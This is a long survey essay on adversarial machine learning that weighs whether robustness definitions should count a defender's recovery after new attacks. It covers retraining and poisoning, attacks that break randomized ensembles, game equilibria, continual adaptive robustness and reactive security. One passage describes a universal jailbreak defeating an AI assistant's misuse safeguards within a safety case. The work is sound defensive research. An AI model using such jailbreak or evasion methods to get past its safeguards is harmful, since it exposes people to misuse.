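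Dalvi and colleagues began their work because they were dissatisfied with restarts. They wrote in 2004 that the only remedy for a classifier that an adversary had learned to defeat was "repeated, manual, ad hoc reconstruction of the classifier". They hoped to automate some of this work, which took a great deal of human effort. Operators therefore did restart in practice, and researchers were already complaining about it twenty years before Dai and colleagues' paper.

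### What the Berkeley group wrote about retraining

The 2011 paper from which Dai and colleagues adapted their game also addresses what happens after deployment. In a footnote, Huang and colleagues acknowledge that periodic retraining may be desirable if the training distribution changes over time. They later call retraining "perhaps the most desirable but also least well-understood aspect" of learning in adversarial environments. Many detectors need retraining even without an attacker because ordinary data drifts, but retraining can also counter an attacker who has been studying the detector and adapting to it.

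They worried mainly that attackers can exploit retraining. The current model often selects or labels the data for the next one, so a small bias can grow with each round. In the attack with slowly increasing junk traffic, for example, each week's detector removed the anomalies it recognised, and its successor trained on what was left, including some of the junk. Keeping all past data makes this kind of attack much harder. For one type of anomaly detector, the group had shown that the number of data points an attacker must control then grows exponentially with the distance they want to shift the model. But a model that never discards old data also adapts less and less to normal changes. Huang and colleagues considered secure retraining in general an open issue.

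However, they discussed it in connection with poisoning and did not present it as a way to bring a breached model's error back under a tolerated level. Barreno and colleagues had come closer a year earlier. In one defence they proposed against poisoning, the defender combines the predictions of several classifiers, called experts, and updates the combination after every round according to how each has performed. If an attack is succeeding, the defender can design a new expert against it and add it to the set, which is effectively a recovery move, though they don't call it one. The defender in this repeated game aims for low regret, meaning a total loss close to that of the best single expert in hindsight. If every expert fails against the attack, regret can be low even when the error is far above what the task tolerates. The defender also has no deadline for adding a better expert.

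## The case for keeping the one-shot game and recovering by other means

A researcher can accept that the game leaves out recovery and still want to keep its definition. On this view, robustness and recovery are separate jobs. The game measures how well one model withstands one set of changes, and the operator's security staff deal with whatever gets through. A system needs both, but proponents of this view would say the robustness measurement shouldn't depend on how quickly the staff respond.

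### Claims that others can refute

Many published defences have failed against later attacks. Dbouk and Shanbhag (2022), in *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles*, note that one 2020 paper broke thirteen defences from leading conferences, most of which had already been tested against attacks adapted to them. They then broke another defence, proposed by Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues (2020) in *Randomization matters*.

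The developer builds that defence by training one network adversarially, creating adversarial examples against it, and training a second network on them in the ordinary way. For each input, the system randomly picks the first network with 80% probability and the second with 20%. Under ℓ∞ changes of up to 8/255 on CIFAR-10, the pair reached 55% accuracy, compared with 42% for a single adversarially trained network.

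Pinot and colleagues had tested the pair with a version of PGD that raises the average loss of the two networks. Suppose a small move to the left fools one network and a small move to the right fools the other. Either move would work some of the time, but an attack that averages the two directions may hardly move at all and fool neither. Dbouk and Shanbhag proved that this can happen with linear classifiers. Their attack takes the networks one at a time and keeps a change only if it doesn't raise the pair's average accuracy. Under this attack, the pair was less robust than one adversarially trained network for all five network designs they compared. *Building Robust Ensembles via Margin Boosting* (2022) similarly reports that the pair's accuracy fell from 60.72% to 37.37% when the attacker averaged the networks' probabilities instead of their raw scores.

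With δ_r = 0.50, the pair in that last test wins under the old attack and loses under the new one. The result is clear because the defence, the attack space and the score did not change. If the rules had let the designers retrain after seeing the new attack, they could have answered with a third network, and their critics would have had to start again. A reader of the published results could then hardly tell a weak defence from one that was due for an update. Certificates also depend on a fixed model. The guarantee from randomized smoothing covers one model and one attack space, so an operator who retrains the model must recompute it.

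This is a good reason to count a failure even if it is later repaired, but a weaker reason to leave the repair unscored, since a definition could count both.

### Equilibria of the fixed game

Because the moves and the score are fixed, theorists can also look for a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies in which neither player can gain by changing only their own. The equilibrium is pure if each player keeps to a single model or attack, and mixed if at least one player chooses at random with fixed probabilities. The results below concern how low the defender can push the error or loss, without setting a threshold for it.

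Pinot and colleagues proved that a game with two labels has no pure equilibrium if the attacker pays a small penalty, either for each input altered or for the distance moved. The attacker pushes inputs near the boundary between the labels to the other side. The defender's best reply is to relabel that zone, which defeats the attack, so the attacker changes it. Without the penalty, the attacker may shift every input, even where this gains nothing. In one of their examples, this leaves the defender with no better reply, so the game has a pure equilibrium. They also proved that, for any single classifier, some random mixture of two classifiers has a better worst-case score, as long as the attacker pays the penalty and doesn't randomize. These results don't imply that the defender must lose the game of Dai and colleagues, where the error only has to be below δ_r.

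*Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game* (Meunier, Scetbon and colleagues, 2021) lets both players randomize and drops the penalty. It illustrates the benefit of randomizing with inputs on a line. Half of the inputs are at 0 and have a negative label. The other half have a positive label and are split equally between −1 and 1. The attacker may move each input by up to 1. Classifier A labels only inputs to the left of −1/2 positive, and classifier B only those to the right of 1/2. Without an attack, each classifier gets a quarter of the inputs wrong. Under attack, each gets all of them wrong. Against A, for example, the attacker swaps the inputs at 0 and −1, and A already mislabels those at 1.

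The defender can instead flip a coin between A and B for each input. The attacker can still move every positive input to 0, where both classifiers are wrong. But the attacker has to send each negative input either left or right, and only one classifier errs in each direction, so the error falls from 1 to 3/4. If the attacker always sent the negative inputs to the right, the defender could switch to A and cut the error to 1/2, so the attacker should flip a coin as well. Neither player can then improve. With δ_r = 0.80, a defender who has only these two classifiers can win only by flipping the coin.

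Meunier and colleagues proved that the lowest error a randomizing defender can approach equals the highest error an attacker can force without seeing the model first. The proof requires a bounded, non-negative loss that satisfies a continuity condition. The ordinary error count meets these requirements for standard neural networks. Under these assumptions, the game always has approximate equilibria, in which the defender's error is as close to the best possible as desired. It has an exact equilibrium if the set of classifiers is finite, or if the set is compact and the loss meets a further continuity condition.

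A defender can use this common value to determine whether the game is winnable. If it exceeds δ_r, no model or mixture from the permitted set can win against an ideal attacker, so retraining within that set won't help. If it is below δ_r, some mixture meets the robust condition. The value is hard to compute for neural networks because finding the best attack is usually NP-hard, meaning that no efficient general method is known. In CIFAR-10 experiments by Meunier and colleagues, mixtures beat a single adversarially trained network by a little more than one percentage point, and training a mixture of two networks took about four times as long.

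Randomized defences also have practical drawbacks. Retrying helps the attacker, as the Nag Factor showed, because an attacker who faces classifier A on the first attempt may face B on the second. *Strategic Classification with Randomised Classifiers* (2025), which studies people who adjust their data to get a favourable decision, notes that existing regulations may restrict randomized decisions in some fields.

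### Training that never settles

Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues (2023), in *Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training in Adversarial Robustness Games*, found a game that has a pure equilibrium. They attribute the difference from Pinot and colleagues' result to the penalty on the attacker, which their own game leaves out. The defender uses a linear classifier, which multiplies each feature (a number describing the input) by a weight and predicts from the sign of the total. The features are independent given the label, and each has opposite averages in the two classes. The attacker may shift every feature by up to ε. The defender minimises a standard loss for linear classifiers that also penalises large weights.

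If a feature averages 0.01 in the positive class and −0.01 in the negative class, an attacker with ε = 0.02 can shift the averages to −0.01 and 0.01. A defender who refits the classifier to the altered data then reverses the sign of the feature's weight. The attacker reverses the shift, the defender reverses the weight again, and so on. Balcan and colleagues proved that this training never converges if there are enough such features and the penalty on weights is large enough.

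At the equilibrium, the attacker shifts the feature by only 0.01, so the feature averages zero in both classes and the defender ignores it. Balcan and colleagues proved that every equilibrium of this game has the same classifier, which gives no weight to any feature whose average the attacker can push to zero or beyond. A formula gives the worst attack on a linear classifier, so the defender can put that formula into the loss and minimise the worst case directly.

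In a test on artificial data, one feature matched the label 70% of the time, and nearly 2,000 others were weak features like the one above. Alternating between attack and refitting produced a model with 100% clean accuracy and 0% robust accuracy. The direct method reached 70% on both.

Supporters of the fixed game can cite this result, because a defender who keeps fitting the latest attack may gain nothing, while solving the game as a whole gives a stable answer. The cycle resembles the one in Dalvi and colleagues' spam filter, although all of these moves happen during training, before deployment. The result is weaker evidence about neural networks, for which no formula gives the worst attack. When Balcan and colleagues trained linear classifiers to tell handwritten zeros from ones, the alternating method did about as well as the direct one if the classifier took a single small training step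 after each attack, as adversarial training usually does. The alternating method's robust accuracy dropped sharply only when the classifier took more steps per attack.

### Different objectives for attacker and defender

Robey and colleagues changed what the players optimise in training. Their objection to attackers who maximise the cross-entropy leads to this problem:

min over θ of E[ℓ(f_θ(x + η\*), y)],

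where η\* is the permitted change that maximises the largest value of f_θ(x + η)_j − f_θ(x + η)_y over the wrong classes j.

Here f_θ(x)_j is the network's score for class j and ℓ is the cross-entropy. The defender still minimises the cross-entropy, but the attacker now maximises the margin. The game is no longer zero-sum because one player's gain doesn't equal the other's loss.

Robey and colleagues tried the margin attack on nine leading CIFAR-10 models. Its estimate of robust accuracy was within 0.17 percentage points of AutoAttack's for every model. The margin attack used 30 steps from one starting point, while AutoAttack used 100 steps and five restarts.

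Training with the new method kept robustness steadier but did not raise its peak. A network trained with ordinary PGD had 46.74% accuracy against a PGD attack at its best point in training and 39.90% by the end, a decline called robust overfitting. With the new method, accuracy was 45.67% at the best point and 45.39% at the end. Under a stronger attack, the best networks from both methods had about 44.3% accuracy.

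The winning condition stayed the same throughout. Researchers can therefore correct a serious flaw in how defenders train and attackers search without redefining robustness.

### Recovery as incident response

If the definition of robustness stays as it is, recovery has to be covered elsewhere, and computer security already has a framework that covers it. The 2024 version of NIST's Cybersecurity Framework, a voluntary guide for organisations, divides security work into six functions: Govern, Identify, Protect, Detect, Respond and Recover. Robust training falls under Protect. Respond includes analysing a detected incident, containing it and informing those affected. Recover covers restoring the affected systems and operations, and keeping people informed meanwhile.

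A photo-sharing service's filter for banned images might stop working because users have found a new way to alter them. Under Respond, staff might save examples of the altered images, send suspicious uploads to human reviewers and suspend the accounts responsible. Under Recover, they would deploy a retrained filter, check that it still handles ordinary photos and older attacks, and end the manual review. Many of these steps don't involve the classifier, and a game about a model's errors would describe them badly. The framework lists target outcomes and leaves the methods and deadlines to each organisation.

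### When a robust model is worth its cost

Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2025), in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, go further and argue that most companies have no immediate need for a robust model. They compare the expected cost of errors with and without one. Let A be the accuracy of an ordinary model, z the accuracy lost by making it robust, and p the share of inputs that an attacker has altered. An ordinary error costs c_n and an error caused by an attack costs c_a. They assume that every attack on the ordinary model succeeds, and in their formula the robust model errs no more often on attacked inputs than on others. The two models cost the same when

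c_n(1 − p)(1 − A) + c_a p = c_n(1 − p)(1 − A + z) + c_a p(1 − A + z).

If both kinds of error are equally harmful, this reduces to Ap = z. If an ordinary model has 95% accuracy and 1% of inputs are attacked, a robust model is better only if its accuracy is above 94.05%.

The rule Ap = z generously assumes that the robust model is as accurate under attack as on clean inputs. In Pinot and colleagues' CIFAR-10 tests, an ordinary network had 88% accuracy on clean inputs and 0% under attack, while an adversarially trained one had 83% and 42%. By the rule, the second network is the better choice once attackers alter more than 5.7% of inputs. Using its measured 42% raises that threshold to 10.6%. But if an error caused by an attack does a hundred times as much damage as an ordinary one, the threshold drops to about 0.12%. Raff and colleagues themselves expect the damage to differ by orders of magnitude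 in some cases, such as a fraudulent loan whose proceeds have gone abroad.

They then add the extra cost of robust training, D_R, and again set the two error costs equal. For the robust model to be worth building, an error must now cost more than D_R/(Ap − z). If the extra training costs one cent per prediction, with A = 0.95, p = 0.05 and z = 0.02, an error has to cost more than 36 cents. If Ap is smaller than z, the robust model isn't worth building, whatever the extra training costs. Raff and colleagues estimate that robust training takes 100 to more than 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary training, and they cite a 2020 survey in which only 6 of 28 companies were ready to assign staff to it.

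The calculation treats the attack rate p as fixed, although attackers choose how often to attack. *When Should You Defend Your Classifier* (2021) models the attack rate as the attacker's choice in a game, and gives conditions under which there is a unique fully mixed equilibrium, where both sides randomize. An organisation that decides against a robust model because attacks are rare may make attacking more attractive.

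### Changing the system around the model

Raff and colleagues turn the calculation into a procedure. An organisation lists its models and, for each one, asks which attacks are plausible and what an attacker would need to know. It estimates the attack rate, partly by checking a random sample of predictions against carefully verified labels. It then looks for changes around the model that make attacks rarer or less profitable. For example, it can require users to register with a payment card, add rules written by hand, or retrain every quarter so that an attack prepared against the old model loses its value.

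They think this will be enough for most companies. They also recommend robust training for the highest-risk models of governments and their suppliers, companies whose models others build on, and organisations, such as banks, that offer attackers a large reward.

One of their cases is a fraud against a Chinese government tax office that used face recognition to validate invoices. The attackers stole photographs of other people, used deepfakes to imitate a live person's responses, and obtained $77 million with the false identities. Raff and colleagues suggest that the office could have used fingerprints or, better still, registered people in person and given each a cryptographic key for signing invoices. A face recogniser that withstood every ℓ2 change of 0.5 might not have helped, because the attackers presented convincing faces of other people.

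In another case, however, Raff and colleagues regard robust learning as one of the few workable remedies. Researchers reverse-engineered the antivirus product Cylance, found a list it used to avoid flagging harmless programs, and inserted text from that list into malicious files, which Cylance then classified as safe. Customers ran the software on their own machines, so the company could not control who studied it.

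Their argument is persuasive for the tax office, but it rests on hindsight. Nobody measured how much fraud the suggested changes would have prevented, and their ratings of different kinds of attack are largely their own judgement. For example, they rate white-box evasion as impractical against an average company, but that rating doesn't suit a company that deploys a model whose parameters anyone can download.

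### No credit for being easy to update

The main objection to this division of labour is that incident responders can't repair a model that its designers made hard to repair. Staff can restore a clean backup after many ordinary incidents, but after an evasion attack the backup has the same weakness as the model in use. How soon they can have a better model depends partly on choices made before deployment, such as network size and training method.

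A benchmark that scores only the fixed model leaves out those choices. Like the first-day evaluation of the two spam filters, it would rank a classifier with 30% robust error that takes a month to retrain above one with 31% that takes a day. This gives researchers who want to publish a reason to build more models like the first, although a security team dealing with a breach would probably have preferred the second.

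Supporters of the one-shot game can reply that this is a fault of the benchmark and that someone should measure recovery across the whole system. Such measurement is mostly a hope for now. Raff and colleagues, who want security work to move in this direction, report that researchers have no readily available benchmarks or frameworks for studying whole systems.

A more modest reply is to report the time and resources needed to update a model alongside its clean and robust errors. The one-shot score would stay comparable and open to refutation, and the new figure would give some credit for being able to retrain a model in a day. But researchers would have to agree on which new attack the model faces, how many examples of it the defender receives, how long the repair may take, and which old attacks the repaired model must still withstand. Those rules would define a second game, in which the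 defender moves after the attacker.

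## The case for writing recovery into the winning condition

Dai and colleagues wrote rules for a game in which the defender can repair the model after a new attack. They doubt that a fixed model will ever be enough. On a benchmark that some of them helped build, the best defence classified only 3.3% of images correctly under the worst attack tested.

### Adversarial resilience

The definition replaces the fixed attack space T with K_attacker(t), the set of all attack spaces that attackers know about on day t. This set grows over time, so it might contain only ℓ2 changes at first and StAdv as well a few months later. It never shrinks, because attackers can keep using an attack once they have learned it.

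The single model M becomes a series of models. An adaptive defence algorithm produces M_t, the model in use on day t, from the training data, the attacks the defender knew at the start, and the adversarial examples attackers submitted before day t.

L(M, K) stands for the robust error of a model M over a set K of attack spaces. Suppose that attackers learn a new attack on day t′. An adaptive defence algorithm has adversarial resilience if it meets four conditions:

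- L(M_t′, K_attacker(t)) ≤ δ_k for every t < t′. On the day the new attack appears, the error on older attacks is still at most δ_k.
- L(M_t′, K_attacker(t′)) ≤ δ_u. On the same day, the error with the new attack included is at most δ_u.
- L(M_(t′+Δt), K_attacker(t′)) ≤ δ_k. By the end of the grace period Δt, an updated model brings the error on all these attacks, old and new, down to δ_k.
- E[ℓ(M_t(x), y)] ≤ δ_c for every t. The clean error never exceeds δ_c.

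The threshold δ_u is at least as large as δ_k, because a model usually does worse against an attack its developers have never seen.

Dai and colleagues leave open how L should combine several attacks. L can average the error over them, or it can count an input as wrong if any attack fools the model on it, which gives one minus the union accuracy. L can also cover attackers who apply several changes to one image in sequence, such as a shift followed by a change of colour. Dai and colleagues think the last two options suit security better, because an attacker will keep using whatever works.

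Whether L is the average or the worst-case error can decide who wins. The ℓ2-trained model with the extra penalty has an error of 30.16% under ℓ2 attack and 51.77% under StAdv, so its average error is about 41% and its worst-case error is at least 51.77%. With δ_u = 0.50, the model passes on the average but fails on the worst case.

### Continual adaptive robustness

Adversarial resilience is hard for the defender, who receives altered inputs without their correct labels and may be updating the model on inputs that an attacker designed to corrupt it. Dai and colleagues therefore also define a simpler problem, continual adaptive robustness (CAR). In CAR, the defender learns the form of each new attack, as one might from a published paper, and can generate labelled examples of it from the training data.

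CAR needs a second growing set, K_defender(t), for the attack spaces that the defender knows about on day t. The defender wins if, with high probability, the models meet these conditions:

- The clean error is at most δ_c on every day.
- While attackers know an attack that the defender doesn't, the error over all the attackers' known attacks is at most δ_u.
- For a period Δt after the defender learns of a new attack, the error over the defender's known attacks is at most δ_u.
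- At all other times, the error over the defender's known attacks is at most δ_k.

The grace period in CAR thus starts when the defender learns of the attack, whereas in adversarial resilience it starts when attackers do. The two dates coincide if a research group publishes the attack. If an adversary discovers it privately, only K_attacker grows at first, so the grace period starts later in CAR and the defender may stay under the looser limit for months.

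The single-attack game is a special case of CAR in which both sets contain only the attack space T and never change. No attack is ever new or unknown to the defender, so only the limits δ_k and δ_c apply. If δ_k equals δ_r, these are the two conditions of the original game. The match is exact only if the attacker always finds the worst change in T(x), because Dai and colleagues define L using that change, while the original game counts only the errors that the attacker's search produces. The defender could replace the model but never needs to, since a model that meets both limits on the first day meets them on every later day.

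Two other research problems fit. In the first, both sets are fixed and contain the same several attacks, so the defender has to withstand all of them at once. In the second, both sets are fixed but attackers know more than the defender, so the δ_u limit applies forever and the defender never has to recover.

### A timeline with two new attacks

In 2025 Dai and Cianfarani's group restated CAR in a simpler form. L is the worst-case error over the attacks the defender has discovered so far. It must not exceed δ_u if the defender has discovered any attack within the last Δt, and must not exceed δ_k otherwise. The restatement has no separate limit on clean error.

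The three definitions can give different results for the same events. Suppose an online service filters banned images, with δ_c = 0.10, δ_k = 0.35, δ_u = 0.60 and a grace period of 14 days. Both sides have long known about ℓ2 changes. On day 100, attackers find a spatial attack and keep it secret. The service's security team discovers it on day 130. On day 140, a research group publishes a colour attack, and both sides learn of it that day.

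The table gives the largest robust error that each definition permits. For adversarial resilience, it assumes the limits also hold between the two dates in the definition, t′ and t′ + Δt.

| Days | Adversarial resilience | CAR (2024) | CAR (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–99 | 35% on ℓ2 | 35% on ℓ2 | 35% on ℓ2 |
| 100–113 | 35% on ℓ2; 60% with spatial included | 60% on ℓ2 and spatial | 35% on ℓ2 |
| 114–129 | 35% on ℓ2 and spatial | 60% on ℓ2 and spatial | 35% on ℓ2 |
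| 130–139 | 35% on ℓ2 and spatial | 60% on ℓ2 and spatial | 60% on ℓ2 and spatial |
| 140–153 | 35% on ℓ2 and spatial; 60% with colour included | 60% on all three | 60% on all three |
| From 154 | 35% on all three | 35% on all three | 35% on all three |

Suppose the spatial attack raises the filter's worst-case error from 30% to 55%, and on day 138 the service deploys a retrained model that brings it back to 30%. The colour attack then raises the error to 50%, and a second update on day 150 lowers it to 33%. The service wins under both versions of CAR but loses under adversarial resilience on day 114, when the error is still 55% and the grace period for the spatial attack has run out.

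Now suppose the spatial attack raises the error to 98%, about what StAdv did to the ordinary ℓ2-trained model. The service loses on day 100 under adversarial resilience and the 2024 version of CAR. Under the 2025 version, it is still winning on day 129, although attackers could upload almost anything they liked for a month, and it loses on day 130 because its own security team has found the problem.

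### When the clock should start

Measuring the delay from the discovery of an attack makes sense for comparing training methods. A method can't adapt to an attack that nobody has described to it, and measuring from discovery separates the speed of the update from the quality of the monitoring. Dai and Cianfarani's group acknowledges that CAR assumes the defender finds out about new attacks, and that an operator facing an unknown one would need a good monitoring system. But the delay before discovery also harms users.

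Software security has the same difficulty. Bonhomme and Dulaunoy (2026), in *Exploited Before It Was Fixed?*, keep separate measures of the time to a patch, starting from the flaw's discovery, reporting, disclosure or exploitation. They warn that if a measure silently changed its starting point, its values could not be compared. Among 59 vulnerabilities with evidence of exploitation before evidence of a patch, the median gap was 7.6 days. For 50 of them, though, the count began when a catalogue listed the vulnerability as exploited, which can be long after the first attack. They also cite an earlier study of 18 vulnerabilities that attackers exploited for an average of 312 days before public disclosure.

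Both versions of CAR can also penalise a defender for searching for attacks. If the service's security team finds an attack that causes 98% error, the service loses at once, even if no attacker knows about it. An organisation that had to report its results under CAR would therefore have a reason to search less thoroughly, though this hardly matters within the game, where the dates of discovery are given. Adversarial resilience avoids the problem because it counts only what attackers know, but an evaluator would need to know when attackers first learned each attack. An evaluator who can find that date afterwards could report the time to discovery and the time from discovery to repair separately.

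Attacks that arrive close together cause another problem. Under both versions of CAR, one newly discovered attack relaxes the limit for every known attack. The grace period for the spatial attack should end on day 144, but the colour attack extends it to day 154. If the defender discovered a new attack every ten days, the stricter limit would never return.

Adversarial resilience, by contrast, can be too strict. Its first condition requires an error of at most δ_k on all earlier attacks whenever a new one appears, so a second attack on day 101 would cut the time allowed to recover from the spatial attack from 14 days to one. Giving each attack its own deadline would fix both problems.

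### Losing the extended game

The limits apply throughout the deployment, so a service loses if it misses any limit once. If its filter's error reaches 61% on day 100, the service has lost, even if it repairs the filter that afternoon. A service that repairs its filter one day late gets the same result as one that never repairs it, and the rules include no next step for either. Dai and colleagues made this objection to the single-attack game, and it also applies to their own game.

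Although the models change, each player still chooses only once, at the start. The defender picks the algorithm that will produce every later model, and the attacker picks attack procedures for every day. A defender who loses can still only restart with a different algorithm.

A long deployment also makes a loss more likely. A team with a 95% chance of meeting the conditions for each new attack has only about a 36% chance of meeting them for all 20 attacks, if the outcomes are independent. In the 2025 training experiments on CIFAR-10, even the best updated model had a worst-case error of about 64% after four attacks, so a team using it would already have lost unless the task tolerated an error rate that high.

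Dai and colleagues could reply that fewer breaches now end the game. The spatial attack raises the error to 55%, more than the task can tolerate in the long run, but the service can still win by repairing the filter in time. A loss is also more informative than before. If the error exceeds δ_u on first contact, the original training probably generalised too little. If it is still above δ_k after Δt, the update was too slow or too weak. If the update reduces the error on the new attack but raises it on an old one, the model has lost some of its earlier protection.

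A graded score would answer more of the objection. In *System Resilience*, an article in an online guide to systems engineering, Brtis, Cureton and colleagues list many measures of resilience. For an engineer who can use only one, they suggest the expected availability of the required capability, meaning how likely the system is to deliver what its users need across the situations under consideration. A simple version for the image filter would be the share of days on which the error stayed within its limit. Repairing the filter a day late would then add one failed day, and never repairing it would make every day after the deadline a failed day.

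Another remedy is to specify what happens if repair fails. Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025) do this in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, for a hypothetical AI assistant that could help people cause large-scale harm. (A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use.) The developer keeps testing the safeguards after release. If it predicts from these tests that the risk will pass a set threshold, it has one month to bring the risk down by improving the safeguards or, in an extreme case, restricting access. Dai and colleagues' definitions don't rule out a similar clause.

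### Failing badly for a short time

A defence that does very badly against a new attack is not resilient under the definition, however fast it recovers. In the timeline, a filter with 98% error on day 100 loses even if the service brings the error back to 35% the next day, while a filter with 59% error for all 14 days wins. If attackers alter the same number of images each day, the winning filter makes more than five times as many errors above the 35% long-run limit as the losing one (24 percentage points for 14 days, against 63 points for one day).

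This happens because δ_u and Δt are separate limits. They resemble two measures that Brtis and colleagues list, the maximum depth and maximum duration of an outage. Another measure on their list adds up the capability a system delivers over time, relative to the minimum needed. A similar total for the filter would rank the one-day failure ahead of the two-week one.

For some tasks, a separate limit on depth is right. An almost complete failure of a face recogniser at a guarded door could let in many intruders within an hour, and a repair the next day wouldn't undo that. Where short failures do little harm, the defender can remove the limit by setting δ_u to 1, since the definition requires only that δ_u be at least δ_k. But a single value of δ_u can't make a deeper failure acceptable only if it is shorter.

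Clymer and colleagues show one way to choose Δt based on harm. They simulate a deployment in which people start trying to cause harm at various times, and then assume that someone releases a universal jailbreak, a simple method that defeats the safeguards for any request. The assistant then behaves as if it had no safeguards, which corresponds to δ_u = 1. With their example figures, the risk takes three months to pass the threshold because each attempt requires a lot of time, so responding within one month is soon enough.

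They call the month arbitrary and the model's parameters highly uncertain, and they leave harms that unfold much faster as an open problem. Still, their method gives a developer a reason for the length of the grace period, whereas Dai and colleagues describe Δt only as "a small value".

### Recovery beyond updating the model

The definitions cover only one kind of recovery, in which the defence algorithm produces a better model. Brtis and colleagues also count a system as resilient when it limits the spread of damage, continues with reduced functions, or moves to a safe state while its operators decide what to do. Their resilience requirements also record the harm to other systems if the system misses its goals.

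Suppose the image service switches off its filter on day 100 and has people check every upload until the new model is ready. This may be the best response available, but it leaves no model to score under the definition. If a missing answer counts as wrong, the clean error is 100% and the service loses.

A defence could still include some of this containment by sending suspicious images to a reviewer at test time and returning the reviewer's answer. The reviewer's mistakes would then count towards the error, though the definition would not include the reviewer's wages or any delay.

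The definition still doesn't cover repairing the harm. Dai and colleagues give the example of an adversary who impersonates someone to a face recognition system. They want the operator to detect this quickly and update the model so that the same trick stops working, but the update wouldn't return anything the adversary had stolen. Dai and colleagues could fairly reply that they are defining a goal for defence algorithms, and that the operator's incident response still has to deal with the victims.

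### Why a stated deadline helps

Supporters of the one-shot game want claims that other people can refute. A developer can make such a claim about recovery by promising to bring the worst-case error back under 35% within 14 days of learning about an attack. Anyone with a new attack and access to the updated model can test that promise, whereas "We retrain our models regularly" is too vague to refute. The promise also gives developers a reason to build models that are easy to retrain.

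Comparing defences fairly would require a standard benchmark, and Dai and colleagues found in 2024 that the field lacked one. They point out that some algorithms may adapt more easily to one order of attacks than to another, so a single fixed sequence could be unfair. Measuring accuracy only before and after each update would also leave out how long the update took.

Cryptographers have already written recovery into definitions of security. *On post-compromise security* gave the first formal definitions of security for communication with someone whose secrets an attacker has already obtained. It showed that useful guarantees are still achievable under some conditions. A protocol with post-compromise security limits a breach to a certain number of messages, after which the channel is secure again. *How fast do you heal?* later compared messaging protocols, including Signal's, by how quickly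 they recover.

Machine learning has no comparable proof that retraining will defeat a new attack. A grace period could also be measured in inputs instead of days, which would fit the case of Goodfellow's attacker, who resubmits one successful image thousands of times. A busy service might receive more of those images in an hour than a small one receives in a year.

Ordinary software security also uses deadlines for repair. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, for example, keeps a catalogue of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to have exploited and issues directives with deadlines for fixing them (*Mean Time to Remediate Is Not a Fielding Model*, 2026). These deadlines don't guarantee quick repairs. *After Cheap Discovery* (2026) reports Verizon figures showing that organisations fully fixed 26% of the catalogue's vulnerabilities in 2025, down from 38% the year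 before, while the median time to a full fix rose from 32 to 43 days. Verizon could measure this decline because it had a list of flaws to check and a definition of a complete fix. For learned models, the thresholds and the grace period would define a complete fix, but someone would still have to maintain a list of known flaws.

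## The case for a repeated game

CAR gives the defender time to repair the model, but a missed deadline is still final. A third response is to let play continue whatever happens. On this view, the robustness game leaves out recovery because the players meet only once. Since at least 2009, researchers have been building other games of attack and defence that include recovery.

In a repeated game, both sides move again after seeing all or part of what happened before, and their gains and losses add up. The defender may still choose a strategy at the start, as a rule for responding to whatever happens. Most importantly, a breach now adds to the defender's losses without ending the game, so the defender does better by repairing the damage after a day than after a year.

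### Reactive security

Security experts usually advise companies to anticipate attacks and look down on those that react to them. Barth, Rubinstein and colleagues (2009), in *A Learning-Based Approach to Reactive Security*, asked how much worse a defender does by reacting. They modeled the defender's system as an attack graph. Each node is a state, such as "the attacker controls the web server", and each edge is a step the attacker can take from one state to another. An attack is a path from a start node, and the attacker collects a reward at every node along it.

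The defender has a budget B to divide among the edges. Every edge e has an attack surface w(e), which measures how hard it is to defend. If the defender spends d(e) on an edge, the attacker pays d(e)/w(e) to cross it. Barth and colleagues compare this to walling off a hallway, where a wider hallway needs more bricks for a wall of the same height. They score the defender by the attacker's return on attack:

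ROA = (sum of the rewards on the path) / (sum of d(e)/w(e) over the edges of the path).

A defender who pushes this ratio low enough gives attackers a reason to go elsewhere. Spending never blocks an edge completely, and no level of damage counts as defeat. Each round has four moves:

1. The defender divides the budget among the edges.
2. The attacker, who may know the division, chooses a path.
3. The defender learns which path it was, and the attack surfaces of its edges.
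4. The attacker pays the cost and collects the rewards.

In their small example, an attacker first breaks into a data centre's web server and can move from there to a database. The web server is harder to defend and less valuable than the database. One set of numbers that reproduces their results is a surface of 9 and a reward of 1 for the web server edge, a surface of 1 and a reward of 9 for the database edge, and a budget of 18 for the defender.

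| Budget on web server / database | ROA, web server only | ROA, both |
|---|---|---|
| 9 / 9 | 1/1 = 1 | 10/10 = 1 |
| 18 / 0 | 1/2 = 0.5 | 10/2 = 5 |
| 0 / 18 | unbounded (the cost is 0) | 10/18 ≈ 0.56 |

The even split is the best fixed defence, because any other division gives the attacker a path with a return above 1. To find the even split in advance, the defender has to know the whole graph and what each target is worth to the attacker.

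The reactive defender knows neither. They start with no information, spend nothing in the first round, and afterwards divide the budget only among edges that attackers have used. Each such edge gets a share of the budget proportional to

(1/β)^(n(e)/w(e)),

where n(e) is the number of past attacks that crossed the edge and β is a number between 0 and 1. This is a multiplicative update: every new attack on an edge multiplies its weight by a fixed factor, and the other edges lose some of their share. Edges that are easier to defend gain more per attack. Barth and colleagues let β rise towards 1 as the rounds go by, so that a single attack matters less and less.

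In the data centre, the first attacker takes both rewards at no cost. With the recommended β, the defender then puts 37% of the budget on the web server and 63% on the database. Attacking only the web server now gives a return of about 1.36, compared with 0.83 for the full path. If the attacker does this, the defender raises the web server's share to 40%, then to 42% after another such attack, moving toward the ideal 50%. A defender with β close to 0 would have responded to the first attack by moving almost the whole budget to the database, which is the disastrous division in the last row of the table.

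Barth and colleagues proved that this strategy does nearly as well in the long run as the best fixed defence, even one chosen with full knowledge of the system. For any ε > 0 and any sequence of attacks, the attacker's cumulative ROA against the reactive defender is at most 1 + ε times the ROA against the best fixed division, once the number of rounds T satisfies

T ≥ [(13/√2)(1 + 1/ε)W]² log|E|.

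W is the total attack surface of the edges that leave the start node and |E| is the number of edges. Their introduction gives the requirement as at least order 1/ε rounds, but the number of rounds required in the theorem grows as 1/ε². They also showed that no reactive strategy can improve on that rate in general. If an attacker flips a coin each round to choose between two equal edges, the defender can't use past attacks to predict the next one. A defender with hindsight could still have put the whole budget on the edge that was attacked more often.

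The guarantee can take a long time to apply. With the numbers above, it needs about 19,000 attacks to bring the ratio within a factor of two and about 574,000 to bring it within 10%. The strategy may well reach these levels sooner, since these are only the points at which the proof covers every possible attacker. A busy image filter could receive that many attacks in weeks, but a company that suffers two intrusions a year would need thousands of years.

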